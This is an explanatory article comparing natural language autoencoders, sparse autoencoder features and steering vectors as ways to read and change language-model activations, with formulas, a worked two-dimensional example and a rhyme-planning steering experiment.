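# Text explanations, feature directions and steering vectors as tools for controlling language models from the inside

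## Activations, explanations and what causal control means

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists in stages, and converts the result back into text. People who want a model to behave differently usually reword the request or train the model further on new examples. Some researchers instead change the numbers while the model is running, or rewrite the part of the network that produces them. To get the behaviour they want, they need to know which numbers to change. Three kinds of tool can help: descriptions of the model's internal state in ordinary language, labelled directions from a learned dictionary, and steering vectors computed from examples of the behaviour.

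Text explanations, feature directions and steering vectors all belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms and how they relate to its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. A narrower question, which is easier to test, is whether a researcher can use a description of what a model represents at some moment to change the model's behaviour in the way the description predicts.

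### One sentence inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", we will assume that each word is one token. Every token starts out as a list of numbers that is the same wherever the word appears. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the list and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own but every layer reads from it and adds to it.

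An activation is the values in that list at one layer and one token. It has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model that many early experiments used, and can have tens of thousands in large models. A model with 96 layers, such as GPT-3, produces 480 activations for the five words above, counting one per token after each layer.

In the prompt "The capital of France is", the last word contains no information about France on its own. For the model to continue with "Paris", the attention part of each layer has to move information from the earlier words to "is". By the later layers, the activation at "is" can therefore carry a good deal of information about countries and capitals. Information moves only forwards, so the activation at "France" cannot depend on anything that comes after it. Anyone who wants to read or change a model's state therefore has to choose a layer and a token, and a bad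 choice can make a sound method look useless.

The individual numbers in an activation are poor units to work with. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the layers to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Most work instead looks for meaning in directions, which are patterns across all the numbers at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) state the two hypotheses behind this approach. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions, and the second is that they fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions almost at right angles to each other. If the second is right, pushing along one direction will usually disturb some others slightly, which is one reason to expect side effects from any such intervention.

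### Two ways of reading and one way of pushing

A text explanation is a free-form description of what an activation or a direction encodes. The most developed way to get one is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA is a pair of language models. The verbalizer writes a few short passages about an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those passages alone. The verbalizer doesn't need a question, whereas an activation oracle answers one that the researcher supplies, such as "What is the secret word?" Both can confabulate, which means making false claims about the input or the model's state. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account by Anthropic, which developed the method and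 makes the Claude models, describes an explanation that quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain them.

Feature directions usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million entries, and on average fewer than 300 were active at any one token. One entry responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The entries have no labels, so a person or another model has to look at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and work out what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an NLA as replacing the learned dictionary with an English description. English is more flexible because, as Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues note in *Verbalizing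 Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a fixed dictionary cannot express a concept that its entries do not span.

To build a steering vector, a researcher has to know beforehand what behaviour it is for, but does not need any account of what the model represents. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference to the residual stream while the model continued a different text. Researchers more commonly average over many examples, making a difference-of-means vector by subtracting the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it.

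Text explanations and SAE features are ways of reading a model's internal state, but researchers can also use either one to intervene. They can edit the text and have the reconstructor turn the edit into a vector, or they can clamp a feature, which means fixing it at a chosen value while leaving the rest of the activation alone. A steering vector is already an intervention, but it is often unclear what the vector contains. Turner and colleagues built one by subtracting the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly". The difference should have something to do with weddings, but the two prompts also differ by a negation, and we can't tell from the subtraction how much of the vector reflects that.

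This is why people try to interpret steering vectors with the other tools. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) investigates why passing such a vector directly through an SAE can give a misleading answer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, inject vectors for 58 concepts into a model and check whether an NLA's text names the concept. Blasi Núñez and colleagues give the verbalizer the difference between two activations, the same kind of object as a steering vector. A researcher might well use all three tools on one problem. They could read a transcript with an NLA, find a matching feature, and then build a vector from labelled examples because it steers the model more strongly.

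### Where the methods came from

Arithmetic on word vectors goes back to 2013, and researchers were extracting steering vectors by optimisation in 2022, but most of the methods compared here date from 2023 onwards. Turner and colleagues published activation addition, which needs no optimisation, in August 2023. Dictionary learning on language models followed that September in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and that October in Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studied a one-layer model. In 2024 Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, a task they called LatentQA. *Activation Oracles* (2025) widened the training data so that one model could handle many kinds of question. NLAs came out on May 7, 2026, at about the same time as a closely related verbalizer and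 reconstructor that Chalnev had developed independently. By that November, Bazzani and Mossing described NLAs as a common tool in audits of models before release. The evidence on steering vectors and SAEs therefore covers about three years, compared with a few months for NLAs.

### Steering, causal tests and editing

"Control" covers three jobs with different standards of success.

Steering shifts a model's behaviour while it runs. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) defines it as modifying the residual stream during a pass through the model while keeping the model's learned weights fixed. The researcher adds a vector that sets the direction of the change and scales it to set the size, known as the steering strength. When the researcher stops adding the vector, the model's original behaviour returns. Steering succeeds if the wanted behaviour appears, largely regardless of why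 it does.

A causal intervention changes a state to test a claim about it. Suppose someone claims that when a model completes "The capital of France is", the activation at "France" in some early layer represents the country whose capital it will name. They can run the model on "The capital of Italy is", save the activation at "Italy" in the same layer, and then rerun the France prompt with that activation in place of the one at "France". If the model now answers "Rome", the result supports the claim. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe this technique in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats it as the same thing as an "interchange intervention" and grounds several interpretability methods in it.

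The test is necessary because a feature may be active whenever a text mentions France and still play no part in the answer. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states that activation evidence alone does not establish a causal contribution. Templeton and colleagues expect the concept named by a feature's label to be reliably present when the feature is active, and they expect changing the feature to produce relevant behaviour. A label can meet only one of these criteria. A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. If the swap at "France" does nothing, the claim may be false, or attention may already have moved the information to "is" before the layer where the researcher intervened.

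A good causal test can be a poor steering method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit a text explanation and steer with the result to test whether the explanation has any bearing on the output. They say they do not aim to outperform existing steering methods. For their purpose, a weak effect in the predicted direction is informative, provided that a random vector of similar size does not also produce it. But it is almost no use to a company that needs a model to stop flattering its users. Conversely, a vector can change behaviour reliably even when the account of what it represents is wrong.

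Editing makes a targeted, often lasting change to a fact or an ability. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines knowledge editing as changing selected behaviour while preserving unrelated predictions. ROME, a well-known method from 2022, edits the weights. It treats part of a layer as a memory that links keys to values, and adds one new association. Researchers customarily check edits for reliability, generality and locality, which *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) illustrates with simple facts. Reliability means that the edited model gives the new answer to the question the edit targeted. Generality means that it also does so for a paraphrase, such as answering "Who currently leads Mexico?" with "Claudia Sheinbaum". Locality means that unrelated answers stay the same, so the model still names Paris as the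 capital of France. Removing an ability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, is harder because the target is much less sharply defined than a single fact.

Causal control here means changing a model's behaviour in a predicted way by changing its internals. The change must be predicted because shifting the activations far enough in almost any direction will change what a model writes.

### Yardsticks

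The obvious measure is success rate, or how often the intended behaviour appears. For their wedding vector, Turner and colleagues could count the completions that contained wedding-related words. For broader concepts, a judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether the behaviour appeared.

A test of steering should measure coherence as well as whether the concept appears, since any model can be made to mention bridges by pushing until it writes about nothing else. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, uses a judge to give each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for whether the concept is present, whether the answer relates to the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. The total is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is pulled toward the lowest one. An answer that is full of the concept and fluent but ignores the instruction gets 2,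 2 and 0, so its total is 0.

Side effects are changes outside the target. They can appear in tasks that nobody meant to affect, whereas coherence concerns only the answer being judged. Turner and colleagues looked for them by testing steered models on general knowledge. Researchers who work on model editing call the absence of side effects "locality". Experimenters can easily underestimate side effects because they find only the ones they test for.

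Methods differ greatly in how much labelled data they need. Turner and colleagues needed as few as two prompts to make a vector. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept and had a language model write the half that contained the concept. SAEs and NLAs learn without labels for particular concepts, but SAE features need labels afterwards, and the NLA's two models start from summaries that Claude wrote. Activation oracles need questions with known answers.

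The three methods differ in how much compute they take to train and use. A simple steering vector takes a few runs of the model to make. An SAE needs a large training run, but this uses orders of magnitude less compute than training the model it studies, and applying the trained SAE takes almost none. NLAs need the most compute. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, the reinforcement learning stage took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors. Reading each activation then requires generating about 500 tokens of text, which is manageable for a few positions in a transcript but impractical for every position in a long one.

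Coverage is how well a method finds concepts that nobody thought to look for. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. Someone who steers a model towards less flattery has already named the concept, whereas someone investigating an odd behaviour does not yet know that flattery is driving it. A difference-of-means vector has poor coverage because making one requires naming the concept first. Activation oracles have a milder form of the same problem. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2025 post on them that they will not answer questions that researchers do not know to ask. An SAE lists its features and an NLA writes its description without a prompt, but neither is complete. Templeton and colleagues call their own set of features incomplete, and an NLA's description is limited to a few hundred words.

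### Why prompting and fine-tuning are the baselines

Most people who want a model to behave differently will prompt it or fine-tune it (train it further on examples of what they want), so Wu and colleagues compare steering methods with both. Prompting is a strong baseline because, as Peng and colleagues explain, developers have already trained these models to follow instructions, and "include the Golden Gate Bridge in your answer" is an ordinary instruction. Prompting also needs no access to the model's internals. A method that needs both that access and a trained SAE or NLA should do something that a sentence in the prompt cannot.

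Controlling a model from the inside might offer advantages over prompting and fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues list the weaknesses of these existing methods: users can get round them with jailbreaks, fine-tuning depends on the quality of its data, and neither shows what changed inside the model. Turner and colleagues add a more speculative argument. A model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have the machinery for eloquent mathematics, yet no prompt will bring it out, because nothing in the training data combined the two and an accurate imitator will assign the combination a low probability. Adding a vector might activate both kinds of machinery together. Whether real models have many such gaps is an empirical question.

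Prompting and fine-tuning are direct alternatives to these internal methods for steering a model. For editing, fine-tuning is the closer comparison because a prompt works only while it stays in the model's context, but fine-tuning has known side effects on general performance. Neither can test a causal claim about one activation. A new prompt changes the activations at every later token, and fine-tuning can change the whole network, so a change in the answer doesn't show whether that activation affected it.

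## How each method turns an explanation into a change inside the model

Editing a text explanation, clamping a feature and applying a steering vector all end by adding a vector v to an activation h while the model is running, so the later layers receive h + v instead of h. The methods differ in how researchers obtain v and how they know what it represents.

### Training two models to translate back and forth

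Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy becomes the verbalizer. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and an activation is a list of the same length, so they can insert an activation into the verbalizer's prompt as if it were a word.

Before inserting the activation, they scale it to a fixed, large length. (The length of a vector h, written ‖h‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) They haven't carefully studied why this helps, but they suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged and so reaches the layers that can interpret it. As a rule of thumb, they use the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer in question.

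The second copy becomes the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to and including the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation inside a fixed prompt, and the method takes its activation at the last token. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, this is the state of a model that has just read a description, not the state being described. A learned linear map with an offset converts the first into the second. Removing the later layers makes the reconstructor smaller than the verbalizer. For Gemma-3-27B, Hugging Face's download page *NLA Models* lists 19 billion parameters for the reconstructor and 27 billion for the verbalizer.

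Training tries to make the reconstruction match the original. If t is the text that the verbalizer writes about h, and R(t) is what the reconstructor makes of that text, the quantity to minimise is the squared error

L = average of ‖h − R(t)‖²

over many activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to length 1, so L measures whether the reconstruction points the right way and ignores how long the original was. They report quality as the fraction of variance explained,

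FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start, because a plain copy of the model hasn't been trained to read a mid-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense about it. They cut text snippets off at random points, record the activation at the last token of each, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to that point. They ask Claude to imagine what a language model would be using to predict the next words. The verbalizer then learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are Claude's guesses about what a model might represent, and the researchers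 acknowledge that they introduce unknown biases. At the least, the verbalizer keeps the summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings through the rest of training.

After the warm start, the two models train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from the verbalizer's texts. The verbalizer outputs discrete words, and gradients cannot pass back through the choice of a word, so it learns by reinforcement, with −‖h − R(t)‖² as the reward for each text. The open-model NLAs use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation and those that score above the group's average become more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from ordinary text. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled while the FVE kept rising, so the squared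 error alone does not ensure readable explanations.

The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluate reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so if one gain of 0.1 takes ten times as many steps, the next takes ten times as many again. Even a modest NLA has to generate a lot of text during training. Bazzani and Mossing trained theirs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 500 rounds with 256 activations per round and eight explanations per activation, or just over a million explanations in all.

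Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, the independent version of the method, uses the same loop, but its warm start uses about 50,000 examples of questions about activations and of predicting nearby tokens instead of summaries from Claude, and its text is limited to 128 tokens. Chalnev measures success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and gets about 0.8. This is equivalent to an FVE of at most 0.6, which is below the top of the range for the other NLAs, about 0.8. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 apart, and the variance of such vectors cannot exceed 1, so the FVE is at most 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

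### From an edited sentence to a vector

Suppose that a verbalizer reads the activation at "is" in "The capital of France is" and writes that the text is about France and that the next word is probably "Paris". To intervene, a researcher replaces "France" with "Italy" and "Paris" with "Rome" wherever they occur in the explanation and leaves the rest alone. The reconstructor then turns both versions into vectors, and the researcher subtracts one from the other:

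Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text).

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add this difference to the model's real activation after adjusting its length:

h′ = h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖.

Dividing the difference Δ by its length ‖Δ‖ and multiplying by α‖h‖ makes it α times as long as the activation h. With α = 0.5, for example, it is half as long. The original length of Δ has no effect, so at the same α, changing one word of the text moves the activation as far as rewriting all of it. The text therefore determines only the direction of the change, and the researcher has to try several values of α to find a good one.

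It might seem simpler to skip the subtraction and give the model R(edited text) directly, rescaled to the length of h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this direct patching and describe it as a more precise alternative to steering. The trouble is that an NLA with an FVE of 0.7 fails to capture 30% of the variance in activations, and direct patching throws all of that away along with whatever the researcher meant to change. Subtraction avoids much of the damage. Let g be the activation that the edited text ought to describe, with h and g both scaled to length 1, and let the reconstructor's errors on the two texts be e₁ and e₂. Then

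Δ = (g + e₂) − (h + e₁) = (g − h) + (e₂ − e₁).

The errors mostly cancel if they are similar, which is plausible when the two texts differ by a few words but less plausible when one is a thorough rewrite of the other. When the intended change g − h is small, even a modest leftover error can make up most of Δ.

The direction is also partly random. The verbalizer samples its words, so a second run on the same activation gives a different explanation, and the same edit then gives a different Δ. Researchers can reduce this randomness by averaging the vectors from several explanations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do in one experiment.

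All of this requires a reconstructor. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an activation oracle as a single model. The oracle has no reconstructor, so a researcher can edit its answer but cannot turn the edited answer back into an activation.

### Clamping a feature

A sparse autoencoder also takes an activation apart and rebuilds it, but it uses a list of numbers in the middle where an NLA uses text. Its encoder gives every feature f in the dictionary a score:

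z_f = ReLU(w_f · h + b_f).

Here w_f · h means multiplying the entries of the two vectors in pairs and adding up the results, b_f is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = b + Σ z_f d_f,

where d_f is the feature direction, b is another offset and the sum runs over the whole dictionary. In Templeton and colleagues' version, training minimises

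‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_f‖d_f‖.

The first term is the same squared error as in an NLA. The second penalizes every active feature, which makes most scores zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the factor ‖d_f‖, the network could reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking every score and lengthening every direction to match. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses SAEs from a public collection called Gemma Scope, which achieve sparsity differently. They are trained with a penalty on the number of active features rather than on their total size, and they set any score below a learned threshold to zero.

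Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of different sizes on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and each explained at least 65% of the variance. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is in the error term e = h − ĥ, the part of the activation h that is missing from the dictionary's reconstruction ĥ. The effect of steering depends on what happens to this error when someone changes a feature.

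Jørgensen and Hansen follow Templeton and colleagues in keeping it. They compute the scores, set the chosen one to a new value c, decode, and add e back in. Changing one score from z_f to c changes the decoder's sum by (c − z_f)d_f and affects nothing else, so

h′ = ĥ + (c − z_f)d_f + e.

But ĥ + e is h by definition, which leaves

h′ = h + (c − z_f)d_f.

The other features, the offset and the error cancel out, so clamping one feature is exactly the same as adding one vector. The result doesn't depend on how good the SAE's reconstruction is. An SAE that explained only 10% of the variance would give the same result if it had the same d_f and score. This is an advantage over the text edit, where the reconstructor's errors can end up in the vector.

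The size of the change depends on the feature's current score at each token. If the target c is 6, a token where the feature scores 2 receives 4d_f, a token where it scores 0 receives 6d_f, and a token where it scores 8 receives −2d_f. Setting c to 0 removes the feature's contribution wherever it is active. Most features are inactive at most tokens, so clamping to a high value usually adds the same vector at almost every token. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed vector directly, steering with h + αd_f regardless of the current score.

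Clamping fixes feature f's score in the sum at c, but if someone ran the encoder again on h′, the feature might not score exactly c. The encoder detects the feature with w_f and the decoder writes it with d_f, and these can point in different directions. Features with related directions might also score differently from before. Jørgensen and Hansen treat d_f as the better representation of the concept, because a good detector may also contain components that only cancel out other signals.

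The alternative is to pass the model ĥ instead of h, with or without a clamped feature, and discard the error. This is a useful test of how much of the model's behaviour the dictionary captures, but a poor way to steer, because the model loses everything the dictionary missed. Even a small error can do substantial harm. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that activations at the first token of a text are unusually easy to reconstruct, relative to their size, but that at layers where they are very large, replacing them with their reconstructions damages the model's predictions much more than doing so at other tokens. The likely reason is that later tokens attend to the first position when no other position holds relevant information, so an error there can affect the whole text.

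### Subtracting averages

Difference of means skips both the autoencoder and the explanation. The vector is

w = average of h over texts with the concept − average of h over texts without it.

A researcher steers the model by adding αw to its hidden state h. Wu and colleagues first scale w to length 1, then choose α by testing several values on one set of instructions and scoring the best on another. The vector also works as a detector, because w · h tends to be larger when the concept is present.

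The method relies on everything other than the concept averaging out, which depends on the data. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the half of their examples that contains the concept. The other half are ordinary responses from the model they plan to steer, which they reuse for every concept to save money. The 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent in total. Because different models wrote the two halves, w can also contain whatever distinguishes GPT-4o-mini's writing from the other model's. The halves can also differ in subject, because the first keeps to the concept's own genre (text, code or mathematics) while the second mixes all three. Inspecting w would not reveal either difference.

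Matched pairs are one way to reduce the problem. For each of the 58 concepts in their tests of NLAs, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 write 64 pairs of passages. They left the first token of each passage out of the averages because it plays an odd role in attention. They tried different layers of Qwen3-8B and settled on layer 12, where the vectors steered most effectively and coherently. Even so, a vector named after the concept in its examples may not steer the model toward that concept. The vector for xylophones did not make the model talk about xylophones, and they dropped it.

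### One activation changed in three ways

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let h = (4, 3), which has length 5.

For the text edit, suppose the reconstructor turns the original explanation into (1, 0) and the edited one into (0.28, 0.96), both of length 1. The difference is Δ = (−0.72, 0.96), and dividing it by its length, 1.2, gives the direction (−0.6, 0.8). With α = 0.5, the push has length 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so it is (−1.5, 2). Adding it to the original activation, (4, 3), gives (2.5, 5).

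For the feature, let d_f = (0, 1) and z_f = 2. Clamping z_f to 6 adds (6 − 2) × (0, 1) = (0, 4) to the activation, which becomes (4, 7).

For difference of means, let the average activation be (1, 4) on texts with the concept and (4, 0) on texts without it. Then w = (−3, 4), which also points along (−0.6, 0.8). Scaling it to length 2.5 gives the same result as the text edit.

| Method | Vector added to (4, 3) | New activation |
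|---|---|---|
| Text edit, α = 0.5 | (−1.5, 2) | (2.5, 5) |
| Clamping the feature from 2 to 6 | (0, 4) | (4, 7) |
| Difference of means, scaled to length 2.5 | (−1.5, 2) | (2.5, 5) |

The example also shows why subtraction and the error term are needed. The reconstruction from the unedited explanation, (1, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with h. Patching it in at length 5 would move the activation from (4, 3) to (5, 0), even though the explanation hasn't changed. Similarly, if the SAE's reconstruction of h is (3.5, 2.6), clamping without restoring the error gives (3.5, 6.6), which loses a component of (0.5, 0.4) that is unrelated to the feature.

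In the first and third rows, the later layers receive identical numbers and produce identical outputs, even though one vector came from rewriting a sentence and the other from averaging two sets of texts. So if one method steers better than another, it is because it picked a better direction, strength, layer or set of tokens. Strengths are easy to misread because the methods measure them on different scales. In a text edit, an α of 0.5 means half the length of the activation at that token. Bazzani and Mossing set strength as a multiple of the median length of all activations at the layer, and Jørgensen and Hansen try clamp values from 100 to 575 on the SAE's own scale. Comparing methods at equal values of α would therefore be meaningless, and a fair test has to tune the strength separately for each method.

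Since every method produces a vector, researchers can also find a direction with one method and name it with another. Blasi Núñez and colleagues do this by having an NLA describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. Johnny Lin and David Chanin gave SAE feature directions to a verbalizer and got passable labels for some of them. They describe the test in a post (2026) on Anthropic's collaboration with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, and warn that it was unscientific and that they don't know why the approach sometimes works.

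*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) includes a baseline that combines SAEs with difference of means for models that control robots. For each feature, it subtracts the average score in one class of examples from the average in the other. It then drops features that activate too rarely or too weakly, multiplies each remaining difference by that feature's d_f, and adds up the results. If it kept every feature, the vector would equal the difference between the two classes' average reconstructions, because the offsets would cancel. This is an ordinary difference of means without the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so anything useful in that part is lost. The filter might remove some accidental differences between the two sets of examples, and the researcher can see roughly what the vector contains from the list of remaining features.

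### Words against dictionary entries

A text edit can use any word, but an SAE user has to find a feature that fits. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan and colleagues give this search to AI agents. Each agent gets a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and a dictionary of 131,072 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. It writes up to 64 test texts at a time and sees which features respond. It needs contrasting examples as well as positive ones, because a feature that responds to Portuguese sentences might also respond to English sentences about Portuguese, and steering with it could then produce the wrong output. If no feature fits, the only remedy is to train another SAE, and a larger dictionary may help less than its size suggests. About 65% of the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

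The reconstructor won't necessarily turn a word into a useful direction. Lin and Chanin fed it the short labels of SAE features and checked whether the resulting vectors pointed the same way as the features. The match was almost always very bad. They suspect a conceptual error in their test. A likely one is that they compared a feature direction, which is one component of an activation, with the reconstructor's output, which is a complete activation. Subtracting two reconstructions would make the comparison fairer. The labels are also very different from the several paragraphs of text that the reconstructor learned from. HyperSteer, an earlier model, avoids this mismatch because its developers trained it specifically to turn written prompts into steering vectors.

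A dictionary, however, is much easier to inspect than an NLA. A feature's score is a weighted sum and a threshold, so anyone can calculate how much each entry of the activation contributed to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that nobody can tell which part of an activation led an NLA's verbalizer to write a given phrase. Worse, the verbalizer is a capable language model and can draw its own conclusions. Chalnev gives the example of reading an activation partway through a calculation to see what the model has worked out so far. If the verbalizer can infer the question from the activation, it may solve the problem itself and report an answer that the model had not yet reached.

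The reconstructor's opacity also affects the vectors it produces. An SAE has one direction, d_f, for each feature, and uses it in a recipe and a legal contract alike. The reconstructor processes the whole explanation at once, so changing "France" to "Italy" can produce different vectors in explanations about cooking and diplomacy. These vectors may suit their contexts better, but one successful edit is weaker evidence that the next will work than it would be with an SAE. An SAE's arithmetic can be inspected, but a feature's label plays no part in it and may be wrong. NLAs may also capture information that a model doesn't store as directions, which an SAE would miss.

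### Layers, tokens and cost

An NLA works at the layer it was built for. In the Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated during training, that layer is two-thirds of the way up. The NLAs that Neuronpedia hosts read layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B and layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B. A smaller one for Qwen2.5-7B reads layer 20 and reaches an FVE of 0.752 on a mix of chat and web text, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. If the model uses the relevant information at a different layer, even a perfectly accurate edit may come too early or too late. Each SAE is usually tied to one layer as well, but training another SAE takes less compute than training another NLA. A difference-of-means vector can come from any layer, and a researcher who has already run the model on the examples can collect vectors from all the layers at once.

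Bazzani and Mossing have partly lifted this restriction. Their improved verbalizer reads 28 layers at the same token and a weighted mixture of activations from earlier tokens. The reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. They tried having it rebuild five layers but saw no clear benefit for reading, which was their concern. So an explanation may mention something the verbalizer found at layer 10, but an edit to that phrase can only become a vector at layer 24.

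The methods also differ in how many tokens they usually change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add their edit at a single token, since the explanation describes the activation at that token. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features at every token, and Bazzani and Mossing add their steering vectors at every position in a document. A single-token edit is the better causal test because it shows where the information is. But if the model stores the same information at many other tokens, it can recover from a change at one, and a vector added at every token will look much stronger for reasons unrelated to the method used to find it.

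NLAs take a lot of computation to train and use. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every position in a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the computation by averaging the activations over a window of up to 256 tokens and describing the average. This works for information that persists across the window, such as the fact that the model is making something up, but it dilutes anything that appears at only one token.

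The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, but scoring every feature at a token then takes only one matrix multiplication. Applying a steering vector takes a single addition, regardless of how a researcher found the vector. An NLA needs the most compute when the verbalizer writes an explanation. Editing then takes only two short passes through the reconstructor.

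Training an NLA is easier to justify if it works on several models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that auditors often receive a fine-tuned copy of a model, and that training a new verbalizer for each copy would cost more than the audit. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA can describe lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model without retraining, and that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model they tried. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report good transfer between fine-tuned versions, though they did not study it carefully. A different base model still needs its own NLA, just as it needs its own SAE and steering vectors.

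## Edited text and edited features tried on single behaviours

Researchers have tried to change how a model plans rhymes both by editing a text explanation and by editing features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found signs that the model had settled on "rabbit" before starting the second line and then written towards it. They had expected it to improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

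### Changing a planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is related to an SAE, but it imitates what parts of the model compute instead of rebuilding an activation, so researchers can trace how features in one layer activate features in later ones. At the line break after "grab it", features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line.

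To check that these features mattered, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both and added a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this at each token, but it changed the line's final word only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words in the middle of the line, so that they led up to "habit" instead. This is good evidence of planning, because a model that improvised the ending would not be expected to adjust the middle of the line to suit it.

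They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The line makes sense, but the injection broke the rhyme with "light". One line they present as a success ends in "hare" after an injection of "rabbit", so they may not have required the exact word.

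Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with text in place of features. They took the verbalizer's explanation of the activation at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout. They turned both texts into vectors and added the rescaled difference at that one token. When the added vector was at least half as long as the activation (α ≥ 0.5), "rabbit" disappeared. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. One line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

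The reported success rate is about 50%. Even at strengths that eliminate "rabbit", fewer than 80% of completions end in "mouse" or "house", because some become partly incoherent. One ended with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This is roughly what we'd expect from a vector that promotes both words at once without giving the model a coherent plan for either.

Much of the original explanation was also false. It quoted lines that were not in the prompt and gave "rabbit" as the final token, when the poem had only reached "grab it" and a line break. The edit could still work because the reconstructor needs only a useful difference between the original and edited texts, even if neither is accurate.

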